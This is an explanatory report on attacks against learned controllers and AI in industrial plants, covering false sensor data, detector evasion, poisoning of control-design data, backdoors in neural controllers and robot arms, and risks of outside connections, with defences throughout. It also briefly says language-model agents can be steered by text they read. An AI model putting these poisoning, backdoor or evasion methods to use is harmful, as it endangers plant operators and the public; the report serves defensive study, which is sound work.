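On the small grid, both learned agents outperformed the MPC until the attack began, then did far worse. The attack barely affected the MPC there but did noticeable harm on the larger grid. In a separate test, false measurements led the PPO agent to charge a battery during peak demand, which overloaded a power line for more than eight hours of a 24-hour period.

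This is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a much more fragile controller than MPC, but it does not show that every learned controller is so fragile. Random noise alone accounted for about half of the PPO agent's losses on the small grid. On the larger grid, the agent scored better with noise than without it, which suggests that its training had not produced a very good policy. The agents also were not trained against false data. A power grid responds differently from a distillation column, so the sizes of these losses do not carry over to process plants.

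### How much the attacker has to know

In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that keeping a learned controller's weights secret and preventing outsiders from querying it may not be enough to protect it. They attacked "safe" reinforcement-learning policies, which were trained to keep safety violations below a set budget. The attacker had no access to the policy and used 20 recordings of safe operation and a simulator of the same task.

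The attacker used this material to build models of how the system moves, which states the recorded runs avoided and how a similar controller would act, then used them to choose small changes to the target's observations. In simulations of cars and drones, the attack caused more safety violations than random noise of the same size in 12 of 15 test conditions. Recordings of a different controller doing the same task generally worked about as well as recordings of the target itself.

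Fan and colleagues also tested the attack on a small wheeled robot. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, but in none of five runs with random noise and none of 20 without interference. The attack altered the numbers that the robot's vision software passed to the policy, so an intruder would already have to be inside the system to carry it out. A plant's failure rate would probably differ, because a small robot reacts much faster than a distillation column and has none of a chemical plant's alarms and interlocks.

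In a process plant, the historian's data is the nearest equivalent to these recordings. A stolen copy could help an attacker prepare, although they would still need a realistic simulator of the process. Keeping this data confidential is therefore more important than it would be in a plant whose controllers follow published formulas.

Good performance figures may not reveal an attack that uses false sensor readings. In one driving simulation, the car's average reward fell by no more than 4% while its safety violations rose from almost none to about 12 per run. Operators who judge a plant's controller by yield and energy use could miss a similar change, because those figures do not measure how close the process has come to its limits.

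An attacker can also reach a dangerous state through several harmless-looking steps. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) describes how to plan such a sequence for systems that use different models in different operating states. In each state s, the attacker tries to force an action a and succeeds with probability α(s, a). If the attempt fails, the system behaves as usual. The attacker calculates which action to attempt in each state to reach the target state soonest.

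In Choi and colleagues' example, an attacker who wants a self-driving car to stop might first create a false obstacle that makes it slow down, because stopping is easier to cause once the car is slowing. The attacker chooses this first step based on weaknesses in models that the car is not yet using. The framework is a work in progress with no experimental results, and it does not yet deal with attempts that cause an unintended third action. If the reasoning holds for plants, engineers who test the models for start-up, normal running and changeover separately could miss an attack that moves the plant from one mode to the next.

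### False inputs to a digital twin

A digital twin is a computer model that mirrors a physical system using live data from it. Some twins now use neural operators, which are neural networks that can predict a whole field of pressures or velocities in milliseconds, while a detailed simulation might take hours. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026), Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues attacked four neural operators trained on simulations of a heat exchanger, of a kind relevant to nuclear reactors.

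Each network had 102 inputs: the coolant's velocity and temperature at the inlet, and the heat flow at 100 points along the wall. On normal data, the predictions were off by about 1.5%. The attacker knew the types of sensor and their ranges and could query the network, but could not see inside it. For each attack, a search program tried different false values for about two minutes. Every false value stayed within one standard deviation of the training average, so a temperature could be tens of degrees wrong and still look ordinary.

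The worst attacks changed the predictions by 37–63%, depending on the network. Altering one input changed the prediction by more than 30% in 9–25% of test cases. Altering three inputs changed the most vulnerable network's prediction by more than 30% in about 95% of cases. A standard check for unusual outputs missed every successful attack on one input but detected at least 72% of those on three or more.

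Roy and colleagues also measured how widely each network's sensitivity was spread across its inputs:

d = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)² / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here sᵢ is the overall effect of input i on the prediction. If all 102 inputs mattered equally, d would be 102, and if only one mattered, it would be 1. For the 40-input controller, the same formula gives a d of 40, whose square root, about six, is the ratio between the effect of a coordinated change and that of noise. An attacker needs only a few sensors when d is low, and gains more from coordinating changes across many sensors when d is high. Vulnerability also depends on the size of the sensitivities. One network had a d of about 1 but was not the most vulnerable, because its design limited how far any input could distort the prediction.

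Some of these errors would also occur in a conventional simulation. Roy and colleagues counted any large change in the prediction as an error, but a correct physical model also predicts a different flow if someone enters a different inlet velocity. In three of the four networks, every successful attack on a single input changed the inlet velocity or temperature. They also conclude from a mathematical analysis that an accurate model has the same sensitivities as the process it represents. They compared the neural networks only with one another, so the experiment cannot show how much of the weakness comes from learning.

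Random alterations rarely passed the 30% mark, which Roy and colleagues take as evidence of a hidden structural weakness. But the random alterations may have fallen short partly because they usually missed the important sensors. A random choice from 102 inputs would pick the inlet velocity or temperature only about 2% of the time.

A digital twin's error affects a valve only if a controller or a person acts on the twin's prediction. An MPC that uses a neural network as its process model acts on the network's predictions at every step. If those predictions were wrong, its optimiser could keep the predicted level within its limits of 20% and 80% while the true level went outside them.

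### Detectors and automatic responses

A plant run by conventional controllers may still use learned models to detect intruders, and these models can also be attacked. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker on a liquid-mixing testbed with an industrial Siemens PLC. The attacker learned when to introduce small disturbances that would wear out equipment and spoil the product without alerting the neural networks that monitored the system.

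Recall, the share of attacks that a detector catches, fell further when the attacker knew more about how the detector worked: by 17–28% with no knowledge, by 29–69% with partial knowledge, and by up to 99.95% with full knowledge. The experiment used real industrial hardware, which makes it more relevant to plants than most work on this subject. However, Pasikhani and colleagues did not test detectors that check whether readings obey the physics of the process.

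Training a detector on examples of deceptive data may help. Mustafa and colleagues added 112,480 such examples to normal records from the Singapore testbed, and their detectors then reached 95% accuracy on data from real attacks. That figure is less impressive because about 88% of the test records were normal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 88% accurate. Mustafa and colleagues also generated their deceptive examples from the same set of attacks they used for the test.

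If a detector misses an attack, the plant is no worse off than it would be without the detector, unless staff have relaxed their other checks. An automatic response agent adds another risk, because it can disrupt the process by responding to a false alarm. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained such an agent on a replica of an industrial network with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. The agent can do nothing, reset one computer, reset the process in one tank, or reset everything at once, and resetting the process may interrupt it.

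The agent cannot observe an intruder directly. Every 30 seconds it receives six counts of the data packets moving through the network and uses them to update its estimate of how far an attack has progressed:

P(stage | counts) ∝ P(counts | stage) × P(stage)

The last term is the probability it had assigned to that stage before the new counts arrived. In tests on the replica, the best version performed almost as well as an agent that could see the true state of the network. But its estimates relied on a model of how the attacker behaves, and a real intruder may behave differently.

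The training data were also limited. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, reports that 14 days of recording produced 40,000 measurement periods of 30 seconds each, while a full model of the traffic would have needed about 100 million, or 95 years of recording. Le and Stadler therefore estimated a simpler relationship between traffic and the attacker's actions.

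With this design, an intruder could delay the agent's response by keeping packet counts close to normal or, without reaching a PLC, provoke a needless reset by creating traffic that resembles an attack. A false high reading can similarly trip a conventional safety system, but that system is designed to leave the process in a safe state. Le and Stadler's agent does not yet take operational safety into account, which they leave to future work. Until then, a plant could let such an agent reset computers but require a person to approve any reset of the process.

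### Testing the defences

Redundant sensors are the simplest protection. If three gauges read 50%, 50.4% and 60%, a controller that uses the middle value acts on 50.4% and ignores the false 60%. An intruder who controls two gauges can choose the middle value, and one who controls a network link that carries all three readings can do the same with a single intrusion. Redundancy works only if the readings travel by separate routes. This also applies to a safety system that shares sensors with the controller.

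Sensors that measure different quantities are harder to falsify together. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a defence for a simulated cart whose wheel encoder, camera and motion sensor provide overlapping information about its movement. The defence uses a cumulative-sum detector, which adds up small discrepancies over time so that a persistent one eventually triggers an alarm. The researchers tuned the detector to raise false alarms less than 5% of the time on normal data. Their calculations assume that it misses an attack 30% of the time, so the absence of an alarm does not prove that the readings are correct.

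Plant operators who cannot afford to duplicate every sensor can use the same gain calculation as an attacker to find the most influential ones and start with those. For Roy and colleagues' heat exchanger, these were the inlet velocity and temperature sensors, and for Ye and Tang's reactors, they were the sensors on the first vessel.

Physical consistency checks compare measurements with laws that the process has to obey. For example, suppose one percentage point of a tank's level equals 20 litres, and the flow meters show 100 litres entering and 110 leaving each minute. The level should then fall by half a point a minute, so if the gauge stays at 50%, either the gauge or a flow meter must be wrong. A controller with many inputs allows more of these checks. Its many sensors can make a coordinated attack more powerful, but they also make it harder for the attacker to keep all the false readings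 consistent.

Measurement error limits what the checks can catch. If both flow meters are accurate to 1%, they can disagree by about two litres a minute when nothing is wrong. An attacker who drains the tank at that rate while holding the level reading steady would stay within the margin. The level would fall by six points an hour, or 30 points in five hours. Adding up the discrepancies over time does not fully solve the problem, because a slow attack looks the same as a meter with a constant error. The check still forces the attacker to work slowly, which gives staff time to compare the reading with an independent gauge.

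An intruder who can also alter the flow readings can make the false data satisfy the balance. They would need to know the process well, as Ye and Tang's simulated attacker does. Roy and colleagues recommend checks on energy balance and other conservation laws for digital twins, but have not tested these checks.

Robust training is meant to make the controller itself less sensitive to false data. One method, adversarial training, exposes the controller to attacks while it learns. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for two simulated wind turbines against a second model that falsified its measurements. The controller angles the upstream turbine so that its wake interferes less with the one behind it. They trained the two models in turn, each against the other's latest version.

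The best controller from this process still produced 7.9% more power than unsteered turbines under the worst attack in the comparison, while the weakest alternative produced 39% less. But some versions got worse at handling normal conditions as they learned to resist attacks, and Quick and colleagues think the training may never settle on a stable result. They also simulated only a narrow range of winds, with no turbulence. A plant operator who used this method would have to test each new version in ordinary operation as well as under attack.

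Fan and colleagues found adversarial training unreliable. It reduced safety violations by about a third or less in one car task, and in a drone task all three versions of it had more violations than the undefended policy. Regularisation worked better. It penalises a policy during training if small changes in its observations cause large changes in its actions, which in effect keeps its gains low. The best version cut violations in the car task by more than 99%, but regularisation also reduced normal performance, by about half in the drone task. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that adversarial training often needs a lot of computing power and may still fail against more sophisticated attacks.

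A controller can also be designed to limit the harm that false data can do. Fan and colleagues found that car policies that drove more slowly, and so stayed further from their limits, committed no violations under the weaker attacks. In Quick and colleagues' wind-farm study, a conventional optimiser lost its advantage under several attacks but never did worse than unsteered turbines. In their simulation, false readings could affect only the optimiser's choice of steering angle, while the turbines kept an accurate reference for the wind direction. A process plant can similarly keep a few critical measurements on a separate, protected route and restrict the learned controller to a narrow range around the settings those measurements support.

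## Can the controller be corrupted before it is installed?

Before a learned controller is installed, an attacker can corrupt it by changing the records it learns from, the training software or the finished model file. Unlike an intruder who falsifies live readings, this attacker does not have to keep access to the plant's network while the process runs, because the plant operator will install the fault as part of a normal project.

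Data poisoning means altering the data used to train a model or design a controller. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data or by editing the trained model.

### The route from historian to control room

| Step | What an attacker could change | Who has the access |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Readings on their way to the historian | Anyone who controls a sensor link or the server that forwards the data |
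| Storage | Past readings and commands | Historian administrators, engineers with write access, intruders using their accounts |
| Training | Copies of the data, the simulator, the reward, the training code | The supplier's engineers and subcontractors, cloud hosts, publishers of ready-made models and software libraries |
| Model file | The weights, or extra parts added beside them | Anyone who can write to the supplier's release server or the plant's installation folder |
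| Supplier update | The replacement model | The supplier's release staff, or an intruder in the update service |
| Retraining | New records, including those made under the current controller | Anyone with access to the historian or the training system |

Cary and Cebul (2020) explain in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* that a data historian can hold sensor readings, PLC commands, actuator movements and the changes operators make at their screens. They urged plants to protect the historian because even a stolen copy helps an attacker prepare. Poisoning the data requires write access, which far fewer people need than read access, so a plant operator can block much of it by giving analysts and suppliers read-only copies.

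Parts of this route exist in conventional plants too. Engineers fit the process models in MPC to plant data, and every PLC runs a supplier's software. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility by sending commands to ordinary PLCs to change the centrifuges' speed. With a learned controller, however, old measurements help determine the control rule, and engineers cannot check that rule by reading it.

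### A poisoned record that defeats every stable design

The strictest result on poisoned control data comes from Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*. They consider a plant whose state x, a list of measurements such as levels and temperatures, changes at each time step according to

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k)

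The matrix A describes how the plant behaves by itself, and B describes the effect of the control inputs u. The designer knows neither matrix and uses recorded data to calculate a gain K, so that the rule u(k) = K·x(k) brings the deviations x back to zero. The plant and controller together follow the matrix A + BK. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which deviations in particular directions grow or shrink at each step, and the loop is stable if they all have absolute value below 1.

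The attacker alters the recorded states so that the plant's state matrix A appears to be A + dI, where I is the identity matrix and d is a number the attacker chooses. If |d| is at least 2, every gain that stabilises the apparent plant destabilises the real one. The attacker does not need to know A, the input matrix B or how the controller will be designed.

The proof is short. Let λ be any eigenvalue of the real loop, with eigenvector v:

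(A + BK)v = λv

Adding dI to the matrix adds d to the eigenvalue:

(A + dI + BK)v = (λ + d)v

The designer has stabilised the apparent loop, so |λ + d| < 1. By the triangle inequality,

|λ| ≥ |d| − |λ + d| > |d| − 1 ≥ 1

Every eigenvalue of the real loop therefore has an absolute value greater than 1, though one such eigenvalue would be enough to make the loop unstable.

For example, a plant with one measurement might follow x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k), where x is the deviation from the setpoint. Without control, any deviation shrinks by a tenth at each step. With d = 2, the poisoned record makes 0.9 look like 2.9, so deviations seem to nearly triple at each step. A designer who wants them to halve instead solves 2.9 + K = 0.5 and gets a gain of −2.4. On the real plant, this gain multiplies the deviation by 0.9 − 2.4 = −1.5 at each step. A deviation of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, and exceeds 57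 after ten steps, whereas without a controller it would have shrunk to about 0.35.

If the data consist of separate pairs of "before" and "after" readings, the attacker only has to add d times the first reading to the second. A continuous record is harder to falsify, because each reading is the "after" of one pair and the "before" of the next. Digge and colleagues give an algorithm that rebuilds the whole record step by step into one the apparent plant could have produced. It does not change the recorded inputs, because the designer chose them and might notice.

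### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes linear dynamics, measurement of every state variable and access to the recorded data. Real processes are only approximately linear, and plants rarely measure every state variable. The designer must also have varied the inputs enough to reveal how the whole plant responds. Ordinary historian records often lack enough variation because other controllers were holding the process steady.

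The controller in the theorem is a fixed table of gains, much simpler than a neural-network policy. If engineers fitted a simulator to poisoned records, a policy trained on it would also learn to control the wrong plant, but the theorem does not guarantee that the policy would fail on the real one.

A shift of size 2 or more is easy to detect if the real plant is stable. The plant's own eigenvalues are then below 1 in size, and the inequality in the proof puts all the apparent ones above 1, so the plant always looks unstable. Anyone who knows that the process settles when left alone should reject the data. The recorded values may also be implausible. With the inputs at zero, a factor of 2.9 turns a deviation of 1 into more than 42,000 in ten steps, beyond the range of any gauge. A shift of −2 gives a factor of −1.1 and a deviation of only 2.6 after ten steps, but the deviation changes sign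 at every step, which a tank level left alone does not do.

This check is weaker for a process that is already unstable. Digge and colleagues simulated such a process, a batch reactor with four states and two inputs, using 15 steps of data and a shift of −2. The design software reported a stable loop, but all four eigenvalues of the real loop had magnitudes above 1. They stayed above 1 when the researchers added random noise of up to 0.05 to data from an experiment with inputs between −1 and 1. With more noise, the attacker needed a larger shift to push all four above 1.

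Below 2, the guarantee disappears. Digge and colleagues prove that for any smaller shift, at least one gain stabilises both the apparent plant and the real one, but the designer may not choose it. In the plant with one measurement, the real factor always equals the designer's target minus d. With d = 1.4, a target of 0.5 gives a real factor of −0.9. That loop is stable, but the measurement swings from side to side and takes seven steps to lose half its deviation, instead of the one step the designer expected. With d = −1.2, the plant looks stable, with a factor of −0.3, but a target of 0.2 gives a real factor of 1.4. These data would pass a check that covered only the plant's apparent stability, even though the resulting loop would be unstable.

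Much smaller changes can do harm if the attacker knows how the designer will use the data. In *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, Russo and Proutiere (2021) simulated an attacker searching for the most damaging changes to the records of a flexible mechanical transmission. Altering the inputs by 10% and the outputs by 5.7% made 75.2% of 512 simulated control loops unstable, while random changes of 20% to the data had little effect.

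Those figures come from an experiment with random inputs, which gives the designer a lot of information about the plant. When the input was a single brief pulse, an attack of the same size destabilised only 0.78% of the loops. The method that Russo and Proutiere attacked can also tune a PID controller, so a plant that automatically tunes conventional loops from stored data shares this weakness.

### Checking the data against what engineers know

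A more careful designer might test whether the data fit any plausible model of the plant. In one such test, the designer finds the model that best predicts the recorded data and uses the remaining error as an anomaly score. Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found in *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* that, to keep this score unchanged whatever the data, an attacker has to apply one fixed transformation to every reading, in effect rotating or reflecting the measurements.

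In the simplest example, an attacker reverses the sign of every recorded deviation. The plant x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k) then looks like x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) − u(k). The data still show the plant's stability correctly, but the valve seems to work backwards. A designer who wants the controller to multiply the deviation by 0.5 at each step picks a gain of 0.4. The real factor is then 1.3, so the deviation grows.

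Tsuboi and colleagues tested the general attack on a simulated suspension system. The loop's largest eigenvalue in absolute value rose from 0.924 to 2.674, while the anomaly score stayed at practically zero. An earlier method that altered the data by about as much raised the eigenvalue to only 1.234 and the anomaly score to about 22,000. However, stealth under this one test required large changes to the data. When the researchers reduced the alteration by about 60%, the loop stayed just stable, at 0.990.

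In this scenario, the attacker knows the plant model, the design method and the noise level, and can alter every measurement as it passes from the sensors to the database. The designer knows nothing about B, the effect of the inputs. In a working plant, however, engineers usually know that opening the outlet valve lowers the level, and roughly by how much. Comparing the data with the known direction and size of each valve's effect would expose a sign reversal, and probably many of the less obvious rotations.

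Designers need outside knowledge of this kind because analysis of the stored data alone cannot prove that they have not been falsified. In *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) prove this by showing that a falsified record from one plant can be identical to an honest record from another. If the designer does not know which plant produced the record, no test can distinguish the two cases, even if the designer knows that the attacker altered at most one or two measurements.

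Shinohara and colleagues propose keeping part of the data in protected storage. Their controller is a form of MPC that predicts directly from stored records. At first, it uses only the protected measurements and adds tiny random variations to its inputs. It then uses live readings to determine how the protected and unprotected measurements relate, and reconstructs the records the attacker changed.

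In 20 simulated trials with an inverted pendulum, the standard version of this controller became unstable every time. A version that used only protected data followed its targets but broke the limit on the one unprotected measurement. The proposed version broke that limit briefly at the start and then stayed within it. The method assumes noise-free data and unaltered live readings, so it is not yet ready for use in a plant. The main practical lesson, which doesn't depend on the algorithm, is that every measurement with a hard safety limit belongs in protected storage.

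### Controllers that pass their tests

A controller designed from badly poisoned data tends to misbehave as soon as it runs. A trial in advisory mode, like the six months at Yokkaichi, would probably expose it, because operators would see recommendations that made no sense. A backdoor is harder to find because the model works normally until the backdoor's trigger appears.

*Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026) describes a backdoor in a model that detects voltage faults in a simulated 123-bus electricity network. A second neural network learned to make slight changes to the data, and the detector learned to treat those changes as a sign of normal operation. The attack worked when 10% of the training examples were altered, and altering more made it stronger.

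On clean data, the corrupted detector was right 84% of the time, against 87% for an uncorrupted one. A buyer who had never seen the uncorrupted version would have no reason to suspect tampering. However, the attacker must add the trigger to the live data when a fault occurs, so this backdoor is of little use without later access to the network. The detector does not control equipment, so the immediate harm is a missed warning.

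Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026), in *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, designed a backdoor that needs no access after installation. They simulated a two-wheeled robot with a neural controller and placed a much smaller hidden network alongside the controller, with about 4,600 adjustable numbers compared with the controller's 100,000. The hidden network multiplies both wheel speeds by a factor that stays near 1 almost everywhere. The robot triggers the attack when it goes to recharge. Inside a square 20 centimetres wide around the charging station, the factor drops to 0 and the robot stops. In a second version, the factor jumps to 10 and the robot suddenly accelerates.

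As a fraction of its full range, the factor changed by an average of 0.90 inside the square and 0.01 outside it in the stopping version, and by 0.93 inside and 0.03 outside in the accelerating version. The range in the accelerating version is so wide that even 0.03 means an average speed change of about 30%, presumably concentrated near the edge of the square. A careful test close to the charging station might have found this change.

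The most realistic experiment used commercial industrial robot arms from FANUC and xArm. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) altered five of the human demonstrations used to train the arms on two sorting and packing tasks, or 10% of the total. The trigger was an ordinary workshop object in view of the camera. The arms succeeded in 8 to 10 of 10 runs without the trigger, depending on the arm and the task, and carried out the attacker's action, such as dropping a screw, in 8 to 10 of 10 runs when it was present. Ten runs per condition is a small sample, but the effect is too large to be chance.

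Zhang and colleagues point out that safety filters based on limits to an arm's position, speed or force can miss the attack, because dropping a screw exceeds none of those limits.

### How much of this carries over to continuous processes

None of these three backdoor experiments involved a refinery, a chemical plant or a water utility. The robot arms responded to an object in a camera image, while a process controller usually reads numbers from gauges. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) notes that most backdoor experiments in reinforcement learning use Atari-style games or simple control tasks in which the attacker can alter everything the model observes. Real attackers can usually alter only part of it.

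Younesi and colleagues' design avoids this difficulty and is probably the closest to what a plant would face. In a plant, the equivalent of the charging station is a state that the process will reach sooner or later, such as start-up or a high column temperature during a feed change. The attacker could not choose exactly when the backdoor is triggered but would not have to tamper with any sensors. They also cite earlier work in which particular actuator states triggered a backdoor in an industrial anomaly detector, so process data can serve as a trigger, at least for detectors.

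A trigger could also be another party's actions. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) uses a series of actions as the trigger. In a simple simulated game where two agents push against each other, the attack worked about as well with continuous actions as with discrete ones. By analogy, someone who legitimately controls an upstream unit could activate a backdoor with an unusual sequence of flow changes, although nobody appears to have tested this on an industrial process.

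A plant controller also learns from more data than the robot arms did. Five altered demonstrations were enough for the arms because each arm learned from so few, while a tenth of two years of plant history is 73 days of readings. Software can alter 73 days as easily as one, but the larger change would be easier to notice when comparing the readings with shift logs. Attackers may need to alter far less than a tenth, since *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* describes an earlier method that poisons only the states with the most influence on training.

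The consequences would depend on where the model sits in the control chain. At Yokkaichi, rule-based limits would stop a command that was suddenly ten times too large, and a column responds slowly enough to give operators some time. The limits would not stop a command within the permitted range but wrong for the moment, like the arm's opening of its gripper. Such a command could spoil a batch or waste steam for days, and could move the process closer to its shutdown limits.

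### Securing the data and the model file

Data provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from and who has changed it since. A plant operator can create one by calculating a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of each day's historian data as they arrive, and keeping the hashes where historian administrators cannot edit them. If anyone later changes even one reading, that day's data will no longer match the hash. This check would reveal the alteration of stored data that Digge and colleagues describe, but not the attack by Tsuboi and colleagues, in which false readings enter the historian as if they were genuine. Detecting those readings requires data that arrive by another route, such as from laboratory samples or a recorder at the instrument.

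A digital signature does the same for the model file. The supplier signs the file's hash with a secret key, and the plant's computers refuse any file whose signature does not match. The signature has to cover everything that runs. Younesi and colleagues' hidden network leaves the controller's own weights untouched, so a signature on the weights alone would still be valid. Signing also does not help if someone inserts the backdoor at the supplier before the release, because the supplier will sign the corrupted version and every customer's computers will accept it.

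A component inventory lists the data sets, ready-made models and software libraries that went into a product, along with their versions. An engineer who compared the inventory with the installed software might notice a second network that the supplier never declared. The inventory is most useful after someone discovers a corrupted component, because the plant operator can check at once whether the plant uses that component. The inventory cannot reveal an undiscovered backdoor, since a supplier who unknowingly copies a poisoned data set will list it as a normal one.

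Retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Zhang and colleagues trained the corrupted robot policy further on clean examples, and the trigger still worked in three or four of five runs. Using software to remove suspicious objects from the background of the camera image worked better, and the arm then completed its task in all five runs with the trigger present. But this defence assumes that the trigger lies outside the area where the arm works. Temperature, flow and pressure readings have no such background, because the controller may need every one of them.

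### Triggers that nobody tests

Testing before release is good at catching a controller that always misbehaves, but it often misses one that misbehaves only in a state the attacker has chosen. Suppose a trigger requires three readings to fall within particular bands, each covering 1% of its sensor's range. A random test state has a 0.01³, or one in a million, chance of meeting all three conditions, so a run of 100,000 random tests has about a 90% chance of missing the trigger. Replaying years of plant history may do no better, since an attacker with a copy of the plant's historical data can choose a combination that has never occurred.

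Test engineers can improve their chances of finding a backdoor by concentrating on the states where a wrong action would do the most damage, such as start-ups, changeovers and operation near a shutdown limit. An attacker who wants a serious accident has reason to choose the same states. The tests have to include combinations of readings as well as extreme values of each reading, and engineers have to repeat them after every update because a new file can contain a new backdoor.

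A plant operator can also keep checking after installation by running a second controller alongside the first and raising an alarm when their outputs differ widely. Nobody has to guess the trigger, because the outputs are compared in whatever state the plant reaches. The second controller needs a separate origin, since two models trained on the same poisoned records may agree on the same wrong action. A PID or MPC loop is a good choice where one can do the job, though none could at Yokkaichi.

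## What do outside connections and language-model agents expose?

Even a model that no one has tampered with can expose a plant if it comes with new network connections. A connection that only sends data out exposes the plant's records to anyone who breaks into the supplier's systems, and one that also carries commands exposes the equipment. An attacker may also be able to steer a language-model agent just by writing something that it will read.

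### Connections that come with AI

For decades, plants protected their OT mainly by isolating it from other networks. That isolation is now eroding, according to *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026), an article in the magazine of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. Even before AI projects, companies had linked plants to their business networks for production planning and to suppliers for remote maintenance. AI projects add new reasons to connect.

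Suppliers often train a controller away from the plant, as Yokogawa does with its packaged version. In principle, this requires only one transfer of data out of the plant and one model file back in. But the supplier will want new data when the model drifts, and monitoring for drift requires a steady feed, so a single export can easily become a permanent connection to the plant.

Learned controllers also increase the need for remote support, because a plant's engineers may have to let the supplier's staff log in to find out why a neural network is malfunctioning.

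CISA notes that some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need the internet to work, and that plant operators may not know about functions that make outside connections if suppliers disclose little. Replacing a worn-out device could therefore connect a plant to a supplier's cloud without anyone having planned it. CISA suggests asking suppliers whether the product can work on site without a continuous connection, and insisting on the ability to turn off its AI features.

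### What pooled data gives away

An AI assistant that answers engineers' questions about a plant needs access to the plant's documents. These may include network diagrams, equipment lists, operating sequences, control logic and safety information, which many plants keep in separate systems with separate permissions. Once a company gathers them in one searchable collection, an intruder with a single stolen account can ask the assistant how the plant works.

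CISA regards such engineering data as highly valuable to attackers because it stays useful for so long. A logic diagram remains accurate until engineers rebuild the system it describes, whereas an old level reading is of little use to an intruder. However, a model trained on measurements may retain them in statistical form after their immediate use has passed.

A long series of measurements can also help an attacker who has a simulator of the process, as in Fan and colleagues' experiments. A supplier that has trained a controller for a plant may hold both the measurements and a simulator, for that plant and for dozens of other customers. An intruder who breaks into the supplier could prepare attacks on all of them without accessing any plant's network.

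The plant operator can reduce this risk by sending less. A controller for the level in a distillation column needs levels, flows and temperatures for its training, but not the network diagram or the logic of the safety system. Engineers can also remove the sensor names and rescale each reading x before it leaves:

x′ = (x − m) / s

They keep the constants m and s at the plant, where the finished controller applies the same formula to live readings. The supplier never learns the actual pressures and temperatures, but it can still see from the rescaled data how the process responds to changes. The method does not suit a supplier who has to build a physical simulator, because physical equations need real units.

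A contract can also specify where the supplier stores the data and whether it may use them to train other models. These terms may not protect the operator if the supplier is based abroad. CISA notes that a foreign government may be able to order the company to act against its customer's interests.

### Ways to cross the boundary

The direction of a connection matters more than whether the software at the other end uses AI. The table compares four common arrangements, assuming an intruder has already taken over the outside end.

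| Arrangement | How it works | What the intruder can reach | What fails when the link drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only export | A server in the plant sends out copies of data, and outside accounts cannot write to it | The exported data, and perhaps the server if its software has a flaw | Outside analysis and retraining |
| One-way transfer | Hardware carries signals out of the plant but not in | The exported data | Outside analysis and retraining, possibly without the sender noticing |
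| Brokered access | An intermediate server checks each user, opens a limited session and records it | Whatever the session allows, or everything behind the server if the intruder takes that over too | Remote support, updates and any control that passes through the server |
| Persistent inbound access | The supplier's cloud stays connected to plant systems | Everything the connection can reach, at any hour | Any advice or control that the cloud provides |

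Read-only export depends on software to enforce the restriction. The two computers still exchange messages in both directions, if only to confirm that the data have arrived, so a flaw in the sending server could let an intruder in. CISA encourages a form of read-only export in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no lasting access to the OT network.

A one-way transfer device, often called a data diode, physically removes the return path. It may have a light source on the plant's side of an optical fibre and only a light sensor on the other. Since no confirmation can come back, the sender may not detect that some data never arrived. The device also cannot deliver a new model or a setpoint to the plant, so staff have to bring model updates in by another route, where a tampered file can still get through.

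Brokered access usually relies on a jump host, a computer that every outside user must pass through. It sits in a demilitarised zone, a separate network between the plant and business networks. CISA advises plant operators to send new AI connections through this existing equipment. This gives the plant one place to check identities and cut off sessions, but it also makes the jump host an attractive target.

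Persistent inbound access is the most dangerous kind of connection for a plant, although it is the most convenient for the supplier. If a supplier connects to 50 plants this way from one cloud service, an intruder in that service may be able to reach all 50.

The connection a plant needs to a cloud model depends on whether the model advises or controls. An advisory model can work with outbound data alone if its recommendations appear on a screen outside the plant network and a control-room operator types them in. If the model changes setpoints itself, the plant has to accept commands from outside. Moving a cloud model from advice to closed-loop control therefore removes a person's approval and opens a new path into the plant. Running the trained model on site avoids the need for outside commands, but the model still needs a source of updates.

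The effect of losing the connection also depends on whether the cloud system supervises the PID loop or controls the valve directly. If a cloud supervisor is disconnected, the PID loop keeps the level at the last setpoint, and the plant loses only some efficiency. If a cloud model that controls the valve is disconnected, the valve may stay where it was. For example, if the inflow to a tank then rises from 100 to 110 litres a minute while the outflow stays at 100, the tank gains 10 litres a minute. If each percentage point of level equals 20 litres, the level rises from 50% to a limit of 80% in an hour.

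Operators would probably notice within the hour, but they would have less time with a smaller vessel. CISA recommends an automatic return to conventional or manual control for any process that uses AI. Designers also have to assume that an intruder may deliberately cut the link when the fallback is least convenient.

### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

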